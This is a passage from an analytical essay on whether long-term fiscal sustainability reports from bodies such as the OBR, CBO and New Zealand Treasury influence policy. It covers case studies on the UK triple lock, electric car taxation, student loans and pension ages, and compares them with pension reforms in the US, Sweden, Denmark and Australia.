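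The fiscal rules can even dominate discussion of the long-term report. On the day the 2025 edition came out, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a Conservative peer, quoted it in an exchange about where the government would find the money to meet the fiscal rules, according to Hansard. She cited its finding that the public finances were in a "relatively vulnerable position".

People who skip the long-term report can miss news about the next Budget. In its July 2025 report, the OBR pointed out that its productivity forecast was high compared with those of the Bank of England and others. It revised the forecast down that summer, and Chote said it had not taken "a work of genius" to see the revision coming. By November the change had taken £16 billion off expected tax revenue in 2029-30.

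Peers had complained about the lack of attention before. When the Lords Economic Affairs Committee reported on the national debt in September 2024, its then chair, Lord Bridges, said that the risk of an unsustainable path had "not received the attention it deserves". The committee returned to the problem in a second report in April 2026. *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026), the committee's summary of that report, criticises focusing too much on short-term compliance with the rules and too little on long-term trends.

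The committee also found a flaw in the debt rule. Debt has to be falling by the third year of the forecast, but that year moves forward with each new forecast, so a government can keep promising cuts for the third year and never make them. The committee proposed an extra commitment that, in normal times, debt should be lower in the third year than in the first. A single planned cut in the final year would then be less likely to satisfy the rules, but the test would still apply to a forecast rather than to results.

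The committee also asked for substantially larger safety margins and proper consultation before any change to the rules. It rejected the common description of the OBR as policing the government, because ministers set the rules and may disagree with the OBR's assessment.

The UK Government published its *Government response to the Economic Affairs Committee Fourth Report* (2026) on 24 June, eight weeks after the committee's report. That October, it used part of the margin against its rule for day-to-day spending to absorb higher interest costs from the conflict in the Middle East, leaving a margin of £15 billion in 2029-30. Lord Wood had warned against treating such margins as a piggy bank. The Treasury replied in the Budget that margins are meant to absorb shocks. That is a fair defence if the Treasury later rebuilds the margin, which it promised to do "as soon as conditions allow".

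### Other arrangements

No American law obliges the president or Congress to answer the CBO's long-term projections or to give written reasons for ignoring them. But the CBO works for Congress, which decides on taxes and spending, so its warnings at least go directly to the people who could act on them. Members can also ask for new calculations when circumstances change, as Senator Merkley did when interest rates rose in 2026.

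In New Zealand, Treasury officials publish the long-term statement in their own name and, unlike the OBR, can give policy advice in it. According to Inside Government's *Long-term Fiscal Statement published*, the latest edition calls for a "proactive, balanced response" to the pressures on the public finances. The officials also advise the finance minister every day, which gives them inside knowledge but makes them less independent than the OBR.

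New Zealand's ministers set out their own plans in a separate fiscal strategy. According to the New Zealand Government's *Fiscal Strategy* (2026), the Public Finance Act requires an assessment of how closely the government's fiscal performance has matched the strategy for that period. The British responses lack such an assessment, which would have exposed the missing £4.8 billion.

The Australian government produces the country's Intergenerational Report, so there is no separate body for ministers to answer. A treasurer who launches the report can attract more coverage than a forecaster could, and cannot easily disown its conclusions. But the government also chooses what to emphasise, and the opposition has a reason to attack the whole report as partisan.

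Australian reports are due every five years and a federal parliament's term is three years, so a government could serve a full term without publishing one. Tasmania has a similar interval, but its Department of Treasury and Finance prepares the report. The department must table the next one by 30 June 2031, according to its *Fiscal Sustainability Report 2026* (2026). *Treasurers' Fiscal Statements* (2026), a proposal from the Australian public policy organisation McKinnon, recommends that treasurers also issue statements on medium-term pressures and trade-offs, to draw more public attention to them.

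| Country | Author | How often | Who has to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Independent forecaster | Every year, with new long-term projections every two years | The Treasury, within a year | The Treasury chooses which points to answer |
| US | Budget office of Congress | Usually every year | Nobody | Congress can ignore it |
| New Zealand | Treasury officials | Every three or four years | Nobody directly | The authors work for the finance minister |
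| Australia | The government, through its Treasury | At least every five years | Nobody | The government reports on itself |

On paper, Britain has the best combination of independence, frequency and a required reply. The arrangement is weak partly because the OBR stays neutral on policy and makes no recommendations, so the Treasury has nothing to accept or reject. Chote told the Lords that 42 of the world's 55 official fiscal watchdogs do make policy recommendations. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government on emissions, also makes them, and in October 2025 the government published its plans for responding to them.

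If the OBR started recommending tax rises or pension cuts, it would be harder to defend against the charge that it polices the government. Instead of giving advice, it could end each report with a numbered list of the pressures it had measured and their size. The Charter could then require the Treasury to state, for each one, whether it planned to act, accepted the cost or disputed the estimate. Some answers would no doubt be vague, but the Treasury could no longer leave the triple lock out of its response.

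## What British governments did after the warnings

On 29 September 2026, ten months after the Treasury left the triple lock out of its response, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Labour Party conference that a less generous formula would apply from April 2030. The OBR had published its latest figures on the cost of the lock twelve weeks earlier, but its warning may not have caused the change, because British governments have had many other reasons to worry about pensions.

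### How to tell whether a warning changed a decision

In December 2025 the Lords Economic Affairs Committee asked Sir Robert Chote how anyone could know whether the OBR had succeeded. He replied that "we cannot run the counterfactual", meaning that nobody can know what British debt would be if chancellors had kept producing their own forecasts. He said he would like to think that the OBR had encouraged better decisions "at the margin". Chote ran the OBR for ten years, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also admitted that the public finances were worse when he left than when he arrived.

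Any remaining evidence that a warning influenced a decision is indirect. A decision made before a warning can't have resulted from it. If ministers cite the finding when they announce the decision, that is some evidence of influence, although they also like to quote independent forecasters in support of things they already wanted to do. A shortage of money or the same advice from someone else may explain the decision just as well. A measure that closely fits the warning is better evidence than a general promise to be careful.

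These checks can also miss real influence. Treasury officials see the OBR's conclusions before the public does, and ministers get private briefings. The OBR gave the incoming chancellor, John Healey, an assessment of the public finances on 20 July, three months before his first Budget, according to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). A minister may also drop a costly idea because the OBR would publish the cost, leaving outsiders nothing to observe.

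### Fuel duty and electric cars

In its first long-term report, in 2011, the OBR projected that more efficient vehicles would reduce revenue from motoring taxes. Electric cars made the problem much larger because their drivers pay no fuel duty. In 2022 the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced that electric cars would lose their exemption from the annual vehicle tax in 2025. He said his reason was an OBR forecast that half of all new vehicles would be electric by then.

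Rachel Reeves took the larger step in November 2025, when she announced a charge of 3p a mile on electric cars and 1.5p on plug-in hybrids from April 2028. In its response to the OBR that day, HM Treasury cited the OBR's warning about lost fuel duty. This decision has the clearest citation of any in this section, and the charge closely fits the warning.

The OBR had been describing the problem for fourteen years, so something other than the warning has to explain why the government acted when it did. Reeves badly needed revenue that autumn, after the OBR had lowered its productivity forecast. The number of electric cars was also growing quickly, so the loss of revenue was no longer hypothetical. The state of the Budget determined when the new tax was introduced, though the OBR probably helped make it respectable. The charge was due to raise about £1.4 billion in 2029-30.

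Over the same fourteen years, governments gave up far more revenue by not raising fuel duty. The rate fell from 57.95p a litre in March 2011 to 52.95p in November 2025, a cut of more than a third after inflation. The OBR warned about this just as clearly in its risk register. The Budget that introduced the mileage charge also extended the freeze.

About one British car in twenty was fully electric in late 2025, so the new charge fell on few drivers, while a rise in fuel duty would have fallen on nearly all the others. Reeves acted before most people had switched, which avoided having to tax a majority of motorists. This may be the best practical argument for reporting slow trends early, since a tax base is easier to replace while few people depend on the exemption.

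### Student loans

Statisticians responded to the OBR faster than ministers did. English students borrow from the state to pay for university and later repay a share of their earnings above a threshold. Under the rules in 2018, the state cancelled any debt left after 30 years, and it expected to lose nearly half of what it lent. That July, the OBR published a paper on the "fiscal illusions" that the official accounts created.

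Suppose the state lent a student £10,000 and expected to recover £5,500. Statisticians treated the whole £10,000 as an ordinary loan, so none of it counted towards the deficit. They also counted interest on the full amount as government income, even if the graduate would never pay it. The loss would count towards the deficit only when the state cancelled the debt, three decades later. A government could keep the loss out of the deficit altogether by selling the loan to investors at a low price before then, because the loss on the sale didn't count either. Ministers who wanted a smaller deficit therefore had a reason to replace grants with loans and to sell the loans cheaply.

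In December 2018 the Office for National Statistics decided to split each loan in two and count the part that the state did not expect to recover, £4,500 in this example, as spending in the year of the loan. When it applied the new method in September 2019, the recorded deficit for 2018-19 rose by about £12 billion.

The decision came only five months after the OBR's paper and dealt with exactly the faults the paper described. However, committees in both Houses of Parliament had criticised the accounts earlier in 2018, so the OBR was one of several critics. The change was also unusually easy to make, because it was up to statisticians, who apply international accounting rules and don't face elections, and because it didn't increase what any graduate owed.

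For the same reason, the accounting change did nothing directly for the public finances. The government had already borrowed the money it lent to students, and its debt had always included that borrowing. Any benefit had to come from better incentives, and there is some sign of such a benefit. The government ended its programme of loan sales in March 2020, once sales no longer made the deficit look smaller. In 2022 it announced that students starting courses from 2023 would repay for up to 40 years instead of 30, which greatly reduced expected losses. Most of those who would pay more had been about 14 at the previous general election, too young to vote. An official review of education funding had recommended the longer repayment period in 2019, so the new accounts were at most a contributing cause.

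### The triple lock

The triple lock began in 2011. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) calculates that the policy now adds £16 billion a year to state pension spending. In July 2025 the OBR forecast that its annual cost would reach £15.5 billion by 2030, three times the original estimate, according to the BBC's *UK's pension triple lock to cost three times more*.

The triple lock is expensive because it ratchets the pension up relative to earnings. In a year when prices rise faster than pay, the pension follows prices and gains on earnings. When pay recovers, the pension follows pay and keeps the gain. In *The Future of the Triple Lock*, Bell (2026), a minister in Burnham's government, explains that the new formula removes this effect. The pension will still rise each year by inflation or 2.5%, whichever is higher. It will rise by more only if needed to keep it at its 2029-30 value relative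 to average earnings. The government expects that value to be a record, at somewhat over 30%.

The following example starts with average earnings of £1,000 a week and a pension of £300, or 30% of earnings.

| Year | Inflation | Growth in earnings | Average earnings | Pension under present lock | Pension under new lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | £1,000 | £300 | £300 |
| 1 | 5% | 2% | £1,020 | £315 | £315 |
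| 2 | 2% | 5% | £1,071 | £331 | £323 |
| 3 | 2% | 4% | £1,114 | £344 | £334 |

Both formulas protect pensioners from the high inflation of the first year. In the second year, the present lock raises the pension by 5%, in line with pay. The new formula raises it by 2.5%, because the pension is still worth more than 30% of earnings. By the third year, the pension is back at 30% of earnings under the new formula, while under the present lock it stays at almost 31% until the next shock pushes it higher.

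According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham sets out plans* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the change will save £15 billion a year by the end of the 2030s and £50 billion a year by 2050, before adjusting for inflation. If the economy grows as the OBR expects, £50 billion in 2050 will be about 0.7% of GDP, equivalent to roughly £20 billion in today's economy. That is a large saving for a single policy, but it's less than a fifth of the 3.8% of GDP that the OBR says Britain needs to find.

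Over the long run, the new formula should cost about the same as linking pensions to earnings. In the OBR's scenario, that link lowers debt in 2075-76 from 300% of GDP to 260%. The lower debt depends on the government keeping the savings, but Burnham has promised them to a National Care Service, which would give older people free help with washing, eating and other personal care. If he spends all the savings on that, debt will end up close to where it was heading before.

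Spending on social care could exceed the OBR's projection, which assumes that means tests and strict eligibility rules will continue to hold down costs. The new service would provide personal care according to need instead of ability to pay. Laura Gardiner told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee in July that a different way of providing care might raise spending on it, but might also relieve some of the pressure on hospitals. The government promises to phase in the service as the savings grow, without borrowing. In the IFS's response, *New triple lock much improved but not perfect*, Cribb (2026) concludes that the savings will not be enough to fund universal social care.

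The evidence that the OBR caused the change is weak. The government's announcement does not mention it and presents the new lock mainly as a way to pay for care. Interviewers had asked Burnham about the triple lock before the OBR published its July figures, according to the investment platform interactive investor, and think tanks had been attacking the policy for years. Some critics did rely on the OBR, however. For example, in City AM's *State pension set to pile pain on next generation of taxpayers*, the Oxford political scientist Ben Ansell used OBR projections to estimate that the triple lock accounts for about half of the coming rise in pension costs. The OBR's most likely contribution was to give everyone the same figures to argue with, but no government acted on them until a new prime minister had another use for the money.

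Burnham also softened the change. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030* that Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite union, had warned that scrapping the lock would be "electoral suicide". Burnham honoured Labour's manifesto promise to keep the lock for this parliament, so the new formula will start only after the next general election, due by August 2029. No pension will fall in cash terms, and pensioners will get free personal care in exchange.

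The deal is not yet law. On 22 October, Full Fact's *Has the government legislated to ‘adjust’ the state pension triple lock?* (2026) found that ministers had not introduced the necessary legislation. They have promised to do so before the election, but the next government could repeal the law before it saves any money.

### The state pension age

Governments can also reduce pension spending by raising the state pension age. A 2007 act scheduled increases from 65 to 66, 67 and 68 over the four decades to 2046, on the advice of an independent Pensions Commission. In October 2010 the new coalition government announced that it would bring the increase to 66 forward to 2020. The OBR published its first long-term report the following July, so the report could not have influenced either decision.

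The increase in the pension age to 67 is harder to judge. In November 2011, four months after that report, the coalition announced that the increase would happen by 2028, eight years earlier than planned. Parliament passed the change in 2014, and the pension age began to rise from 66 in April 2026. The OBR's long-term figures supported the decision. But the coalition was already cutting the large deficit left by the financial crisis, and the Pensions Commission had already largely persuaded politicians that people would have to retire later.

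Since then, warnings have led mostly to more reviews. In 2017 the government accepted a recommendation to raise the state pension age to 68 between 2037 and 2039, instead of between 2044 and 2046, but it never changed the law. In 2023 ministers completed a second review and left the decision until after the next election. A third review began in July 2025. There was a reasonable case for delay, because life expectancy was rising more slowly than earlier projections had assumed. Still, the OBR's baseline includes an increase to 68 in the late 2030s, so it counts a saving that ministers have accepted in principle but not enacted. Governments have promised people ten years' notice of any change, so Parliament would have to act by about 2027 for the increase to begin in 2037.

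The increases that did happen were large, especially for women, whose pension age had been 60 until 2010. Yet state pension spending grew from 4.3% of GDP in 2010 to 4.9%, according to the IFS, partly because of the triple lock. Bell says that Conservative governments in effect paid for the lock by raising the pension age, which hit people on low incomes hardest. He is a Labour minister criticising his opponents, but the higher pension age did take years of pension from people in their early sixties, while the triple lock raised payments to those already drawing one.

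Women born in the 1950s campaigned for years against having to wait longer for their state pensions. In 2011 the government limited the extra delay from its new timetable to 18 months, but it kept the increase in the pension age. A higher pension age affects a few birth years at a time and takes nothing from people who already have a pension, so it is easier to defend than a cut for all pensioners at once.

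### Plans to borrow less

Despite these measures, underlying debt grew by 24% of GDP over fifteen years, according to *Unsustainable, unpredictable, and unfair* (2025), a summary of OBR findings by the Intergenerational Foundation, a campaign group. In eight of the last nine sets of fiscal rules, governments committed to reducing some measure of debt as a share of GDP, but they did not do so.

Chote describes a typical Budget as "Augustinian", after the saint who prayed to be made chaste, but not yet. The chancellor borrows more in the next year or two and plans to tighten policy in the later year that the fiscal rule applies to. But the fifth year of one plan eventually becomes the first year of another. At that point, Chote told the Lords, a chancellor is "more likely to be giving away than not". This is how governments since the pandemic could keep planning to borrow about 2% of GDP while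 borrowing about 5%.

Governments dropped some planned measures before they had much effect. In September 2021 Boris Johnson's government announced a new tax on earnings to pay for health and social care, but its successor scrapped the tax a year later. Chote's main worry is whether governments can take difficult decisions and "get them to stick in Parliament".

The Treasury acknowledged the problem in its November 2025 response, quoting the OBR's finding that governments had generally not tightened policy when forecasts worsened. It claimed that this time was different because the new Budget more than offset the deterioration from 2029-30. This answered the warning directly, but the tightening was to come four years later, and within a week of the Budget Chote told the Lords it was "yet another Augustinian fiscal package".

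Only some of the debt can fairly be blamed on ministers who ignored the OBR. The pandemic and the energy crisis would have required heavy borrowing under almost any government. Andy King, Chote's former colleague, doubted that tighter policy in the years after the financial crisis would have been better for the country. Governments have also raised taxes, which the OBR expects to reach 43% of GDP in 2030-31, up from 37% in 2019-20. David Miles told the Lords that the long freeze in income tax thresholds was by far the biggest measure behind the increase. Much of the extra revenue went on higher spending, so borrowing remained high.

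### The October 2026 Budget

Healey's first Budget, the first since the OBR's July report, came at a difficult time. According to HM Treasury, the conflict in the Middle East has led the OBR to raise its spring forecast for government debt interest by an average of £14 billion a year.

The Budget followed the familiar pattern. According to the OBR's summary of its new forecast, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Hall-Strutt, 2026), Healey's decisions add to borrowing in the near term and reduce it later. The Treasury describes the same package as "fully funded over the forecast". Both statements can be true if later savings pay for earlier giveaways, but the funding then depends on a future chancellor carrying out the plan.

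The March forecast, as reported in Newswav's *Spring statement 2026* (2026), had borrowing falling from 4.3% of GDP in 2025-26 to 1.6% in 2030-31. The October plan has it reaching a similar level, 1.8%, a year later, in 2031-32. Borrowing may already have fallen somewhat. The 4.3% figure is lower than the about 5% of recent years, and the Treasury says Britain has made the biggest reduction in borrowing in the G20 this year.

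Even if Healey carries out the whole plan, it will only stabilise debt at a high level. King explained to the Lords that this is not enough, because if a shock adds about 10% of GDP to debt once a decade, debt has to fall by about 1% of GDP in each normal year just to end up where it started. He recalled that the OBR's own estimate was 1% to 2% a year. The 3.8% of GDP that the OBR calculated in July for long-term pressures is about a third more than the entire planned improvement in the primary balance by 2030-31, and would come on top of it.

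### What governments found easier to do

Of the four cases, the student loan accounts changed fastest, because statisticians could correct them without taking money from anyone. The electric car charge took much longer, but it affected few voters when Reeves announced it. Freezing tax thresholds raised far more money from far more people. It worked because their tax bills rose with their pay, so nobody had to defend higher tax rates.

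Governments found it much harder to take a visible benefit away from people already receiving it. In 2024 Reeves stopped winter fuel payments, which help with heating bills, for most pensioners. The saving was well under 0.1% of GDP, but in the summer of 2025 she restored the payments to most of those who had lost them. The government also gave up most of its planned savings from disability benefits that summer, as the BBC noted in its report on the OBR's findings. Labour had one of the largest majorities in modern British history when it made both reversals.

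The measures that lasted usually spared existing recipients. Existing pensioners kept their pensions when the pension age rose, and existing graduates kept their 30-year limit when new students got a 40-year one. Burnham's new triple lock affects people already retired, so it would be an exception if it became law and survived the next election. But he was able to announce it partly because he gave pensioners something in return, whose cost may cancel out the saving the OBR had identified.

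## What happened in other countries, and why some warnings led to action

Governments outside Britain have also struggled to cut pensions, but a few have managed it, sometimes long before the money was due to run out. At the July 2026 hearing of the Lords Economic Affairs Committee, Lord Prentis asked the OBR whether any government had corrected a debt path like Britain's without being forced to by a "monumental crisis". Tom Josephs replied that many countries had faced the problem properly only in a fiscal crisis, but he gave Britain after 1945 as an exception, because its debt fell rapidly for about three decades. Lord Prentis objected that the Second World War was itself a crisis. Josephs answered that the war had created the debt, but no fiscal crisis had forced the government to reduce it.

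The example is also weak because Britain was reducing a debt it already had, which nobody needed a projection to notice. Economic growth well above the interest rate accounted for much of the reduction. A growing workforce and regulations that held down interest rates also helped, and governments could keep deficits low partly because they were spending less on defence. Josephs acknowledged that Britain has none of these advantages now.

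Pension reforms are a better test, because several governments have changed pensions long before the savings were needed. Public pension schemes often have their own accounts and only a few main settings, such as the contribution rate and the pension age, so it is fairly easy to see what a government changed and when.

### Social Security in 1983

The US Social Security scheme pays pensions from a payroll tax and its reserves. It cannot borrow from the public, so if the reserves run out it can pay only what the tax brings in. Congress had strengthened the scheme's finances in 1977, but the economy then did much worse than expected. Prices rose by 13.5% in 1980 instead of the projected 4.7%, while wages fell by 4.9% after inflation instead of growing by 2.4% (Huston and Nuschler, *Social Security*, 2022). Pensions rose with prices but tax revenue rose only with wages, so costs grew faster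 than revenue.

Congress first passed temporary measures. In 1980 it redirected some tax revenue from the scheme's disability fund to its retirement fund, intending to cover pensions for about another year. In 1981 it let the funds borrow from each other and from a health insurance fund. That kept the scheme solvent until June 1983. Without a new law, it could not have paid benefits on time from July, according to Svahn and Ross's *Social Security Amendments of 1983*.

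President Reagan's first reform plan, in 1981, relied heavily on benefit cuts and won little support. He then set up a commission led by the economist Alan Greenspan, with members chosen by the president and the leaders of both houses of Congress. The commission agreed on the size of the shortfall but not on how to close it, and by December 1982 it was deadlocked. Five of its members then began meeting semi-secretly with White House officials. Reagan and Tip O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, followed the talks through intermediaries and did not commit publicly until the last day, so neither had to defend a concession before the other had made one.

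The negotiators balanced higher revenue against lower benefits. They brought forward payroll tax increases, taxed part of better-off pensioners' benefits, and delayed that year's cost-of-living increase by six months. These and other measures closed about two-thirds of the projected 75-year shortfall. Congress closed the rest, mainly by raising the full pension age from 65 to 67 in steps ending in 2027. The House adopted the higher age by only 228 votes to 202, with most Republicans in favour and most Democrats against, although only people born in 1960 or later, who were then 23 or younger, would have to wait until 67.

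Robert Ball, one of the five negotiators, later wrote that the commission itself was "not an example of a successful bipartisan commission". He credited the private talks, the participants' flexibility and the threat of insolvency. The threat explains why Congress acted when it did, since it had known about the scheme's weak finances throughout the 1970s. It doesn't explain why Congress planned for the next 75 years when a smaller package would have been enough to keep paying benefits. Part of the reason is that the long-term work already existed. J. J. Pickle, the congressman who proposed the higher pension age, had put a similar increase in a bill two years earlier, when Congress felt too little urgency to pass it.

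### American warnings since then

In every annual report since 1984, the Social Security trustees have projected a shortfall over the next 75 years. Presidents have appointed more commissions. One agreed unanimously in 2001 on a report with three alternative plans, and another proposed changes in 2010. Congress did not act on either commission's Social Security proposals.

The deadline is approaching again. In June 2026 the Social Security Trustees projected that the retirement fund's reserves would run out in 2032, after which the fund could pay 78% of benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) narrows the date to the last quarter of that year. The better-known date of 2034 is based on the assumption that Congress will again let money move between the retirement and disability funds.

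Social Security's 75-year shortfall is 4.42% of the earnings that the payroll tax covers, compared with 1.80% before the 1983 reform. Methods have changed since then, so the comparison is rough. But the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) also puts the shortfall at 2.3 times what the trustees projected in 2010. Some of the recent increase was outside Congress's control. The largest single cause of the latest deterioration was that the trustees lowered their assumption about births from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman. Congress also made the shortfall worse with the 2025 tax law, which reduces the income tax that pensioners pay on their benefits. That tax goes to the Social Security funds.

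The 1983 law even contains an automatic brake on benefits. If reserves fall below 20% of a year's spending, benefits rise with prices or wages, whichever grow more slowly. The brake has never been triggered, and reserves stood at 151% of a year's spending at the start of 2026. On current projections, they would fall below 20% only shortly before running out. The brake would also save little in a normal year, when wages grow faster than prices, because benefits already follow prices.

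The CBO's warnings about the whole budget have been no more effective. Federal debt was about 35% of GDP in 2007 and 99% at the end of 2025, and the CBO expects it to pass the record of 106% set in 1946. The financial crisis and the pandemic explain much of the increase, but they don't explain the 2025 tax law, which the CBO estimates will add $4.7 trillion to deficits over ten years. New tariffs were expected to bring in $3.0 trillion, before the Supreme Court struck some of them down. Congress had the CBO's published estimates of the tax law's cost before the final votes.

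Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, supported the law. When the CBO updated its long-term projections in February 2026, he said they confirmed "what we already know", that the path was unsustainable (House Budget Committee, *Chairman Arrington Statement on CBO Long-Term Budget Outlook*, 2026). In the same statement, he praised the previous year's "permanent tax relief", blamed "autopilot spending" and called for another bipartisan commission.

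Arrington could fairly cite growth. Auerbach and Gale note that the CBO now expects a larger economy, so it slightly lowered its projection of the debt ratio in 2035 despite the tax law. It still raised its projection for 2055, largely because of policy changes.

Democrats use the CBO's figures too. In 2026, while Republicans held power, Senator Merkley requested new debt projections, which put the cost of higher interest rates on record. But Democrats had borrowed about $1.9 trillion for a pandemic relief law in 2021. Almost everyone in Congress can accept that the debt is unsustainable, because the CBO publishes its projection without recommending whose taxes should rise or whose benefits should fall.

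### Sweden's automatic brake

Sweden replaced its public pension scheme in the 1990s and gave the new one a brake that takes effect much earlier than the American one. According to *Politics and Organized Interests in Swedish Pension Policy* (Anderson, 2021), the National Insurance Board predicted in 1987 that the old scheme would rapidly use up its reserves and need politically unsustainable increases in contributions. A severe economic crisis between 1991 and 1995 then widened the gap between contributions and pensions. Five parties with about 80% of the seats in parliament agreed on a new scheme in 1994 and completed the legislation in 1998.

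Politicians of the left and the right wanted to avoid another fight like the one in the late 1950s, when Swedes went to the polls four times in four years over pensions. They set up a Pensions Group to oversee the scheme and agreed that no party in the group could be outvoted on changes to it.

In the new scheme, contributions go into a personal account that grows in line with average wages. The account is a record of what the scheme owes, because most of the money goes straight to today's pensioners. People's pensions depend on their account balance at retirement and on the remaining life expectancy of people their age. Linking accounts to average wages keeps pensioners' incomes in step with workers', but it also means that the scheme's promises grow faster than its revenue if the number of workers falls.

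The brake deals with this risk. Each year the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Mathematical Description of the Balance Ratio* requires a simple calculation:

balance ratio = (contribution asset + reserve fund) / pension liability

The pension liability is what the scheme owes to workers and pensioners. The contribution asset is a year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying money in and drawing it out. *Reasons, design and performance of the Swedish automatic balance mechanism* (Settergren, 2019) gives an example in which the average krona comes from someone aged 42 and goes to someone aged 72, so the contribution asset is thirty times a year's contributions. If the ratio of assets to liability falls below 1, the scheme owes more than it has, and all accounts and pensions grow more slowly than wages until the balance recovers, though pensions can catch up later.

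For 2011 the ratio was 0.9549, which lowered the yearly adjustment by 4.5%, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2009*. If average wages grew by 3%, pensions would normally rise by about 1.4%, because Swedish pensioners get larger pensions at the start in exchange for smaller increases later. With the 2011 ratio, pensions would instead fall by about 3.2%.

Settergren, the agency's head of analysis, explains that the designers avoided forecasts and expert judgement because they feared that "such rules, or humans" would break down under political pressure if the experts concluded that pensions had to fall. The calculation uses only data from two years earlier, so officials cannot improve the result by assuming higher growth in 2060.

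The brake has been triggered only once, in 2010, after the financial crisis. It stayed on for several years, and pensions fell in 2010, 2011 and 2014. Each time, parliament cut pensioners' taxes, which offset some or all of their loss. The pension scheme recovered, but the ordinary budget covered part of the cost. In 2014 the Pensions Group also agreed to change the calculations so that pensions would move more smoothly. Settergren concluded that the brake secures the scheme's finances, with some conditions, but that nobody really knows whether voters accept it.

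The scheme now has the opposite problem. The balance ratio rose from 1.03 in 2019 to 1.17 in 2026. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Pensionsmyndighetens presentation* (2026) attributes this to higher pension ages, gains in the reserve fund and more people paying contributions. All eight parties in parliament, which now belong to the Pensions Group, agreed that the scheme should pay out a third of any surplus above a ratio of 1.15. At the 2026 ratio of 1.1695, this would have raised pensions by an extra 0.65%. The Swedish government's *Utdelning av överskott i inkomstpensionssystemet* (2026) cites an official inquiry's 2004 proposal for a lower threshold of 1.10.

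The pensions magazine IPE reported that nobody in parliament put forward a motion against the bill. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange rapport 2025* gives a ratio of 1.1472 for 2027, the first year of the new rule, so there will be no payout that year. Parties that wanted to win votes could have chosen a lower threshold that paid out at once. Their restraint is better evidence of a durable agreement than the use of the brake in 2010, when parliament spent money to soften its effect.

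### Rules based on life expectancy and projections

Denmark has tied its pension age to life expectancy since a cross-party agreement in 2006. Parliament reviews the age every five years, and each increase takes effect about fifteen years later. The age is 67 now and will rise to 68 in 2030, 69 in 2035 and 70 in 2040, according to The Independent's *‘Unrealistic and unreasonable’*. Parliament has to vote for each increase, so the rule is less automatic than the Swedish brake, but a government that wants to stop one has to break a public agreement.

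The Danish rule is under political pressure. Before parliament approved the rise to 70, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen said her party no longer believed in automatic increases and wanted to renegotiate them, as The Local's *Denmark to get ‘highest retirement age in Europe’* (2025) reports. In 2022 a government commission had proposed that the pension age rise more slowly than life expectancy, and thought the public finances could afford this. The rule became an issue in talks on forming a government in 2026, but that August the four governing parties and two centre-right parties outside the government reconfirmed it, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen og blå partier genbekræfter forlig om pensionsalder* (2026).

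In 2012 the Netherlands adopted a rule that added a year to the pension age for each extra year of life expectancy, but a 2019 agreement with unions and employers reduced this to eight months. Slovakia also linked its pension age to life expectancy, but capped the age at 64 in 2019 and restored the link three years later.

Other countries are still adopting such rules. Sweden linked its pension ages to life expectancy from 2026, and an analyst at the Pensions Agency told IPE that this is why the scheme's assets exceed its liabilities for the next 75 years even in a pessimistic scenario. In November 2026 the Norwegian government proposed a similar link starting in 2029. Xinhua's *Norway proposes gradual rise in pension age from 2029* (2026) reports that people born in 1967 would wait about three months longer for their pensions, and those born in the late 1990s might have a standard pension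 age of about 70. Norway also proposes a lifelong supplement for people with long careers who need to stop working early. It has a very large state investment fund, so no fiscal crisis is forcing it to act.

Slovakia also tried to build a long-term projection into its yearly budget. Its fiscal council calculates a version of the fiscal gap, measured over fifty years against a legal ceiling on debt. A 2022 law introduced spending limits meant to shrink that gap step by step. The law has not achieved much so far, since Slovakia still ran deficits of about 5% of GDP in 2023 and 2024.

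A limit based on a fifty-year projection is also easier to dispute than the Swedish ratio. New population figures alone added 71 points to the OBR's projection of British debt between 2024 and 2026. Under a rule like Slovakia's, a revision of that size would change how much ministers may spend next year, so they would have good reason to dispute the assumptions.

### Persuasion in Australia and New Zealand

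Australia has no such rule, but it did raise its pension age. In the May 2009 Budget, seven years after the first Intergenerational Report, Kevin Rudd's Labor government announced that the age would rise from 65 to 67 between 2017 and 2023. The increase happened on schedule, under governments of both main parties.

Concern about ageing is a more plausible motive for raising Australia's pension age than the budget deficit that the financial crisis had just caused, because the saving would not begin for eight years. By then, both parties had the same figures on ageing from two Intergenerational Reports. The government also had a more immediate reason, since the same Budget increased pension payments and the higher age would help to cover the cost in later decades. John Howard's government, which published both reports, had left the age at 65.

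The next attempt failed. In 2014 Tony Abbott's government proposed raising the pension age to 70 by 2035, but could not get the change through the Senate, and Scott Morrison abandoned it in 2018. The projections had not improved much in the meantime, but Abbott's proposal came in an unpopular Budget full of other cuts and offered pensioners nothing in return.

New Zealand's experience is more discouraging for people who write long-term reports. Its pension age rose quickly, from 60 in 1992 to 65 in 2001, because the government was short of money. The Treasury didn't publish its first long-term statement until 2006, and after two decades of official warnings the age is still 65. In 2017 the prime minister, Bill English, proposed raising it to 67 between 2037 and 2040, but he lost power that year and the new government dropped the plan.

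New Zealand's politicians have taken some action on ageing. A 2001 law set up an investment fund to pay part of the future cost of pensions, but this too came before the first long-term statement. Australia and New Zealand publish similar reports over similar horizons, so their different results suggest that the reports themselves have very little effect.

### What statistical studies can and cannot measure

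Case studies can mislead, because people tend to remember the successes. Economists have therefore compared many countries at once, but they have mostly studied fiscal councils (independent bodies such as the OBR) rather than long-term reports. *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (Debrun and Kinda, 2014) found that well-designed councils, but not councils in general, were associated with stronger budget balances and more accurate forecasts. The features that mattered were independence from politicians, a role in producing or assessing forecasts, a strong presence in public debate and responsibility for monitoring fiscal rules. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) found that European countries with councils made less optimistic forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules.

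These are correlations. Countries that already want to control their borrowing may be more likely to set up a strong council, and many councils date from the years after the financial crisis, when governments were cutting deficits anyway.

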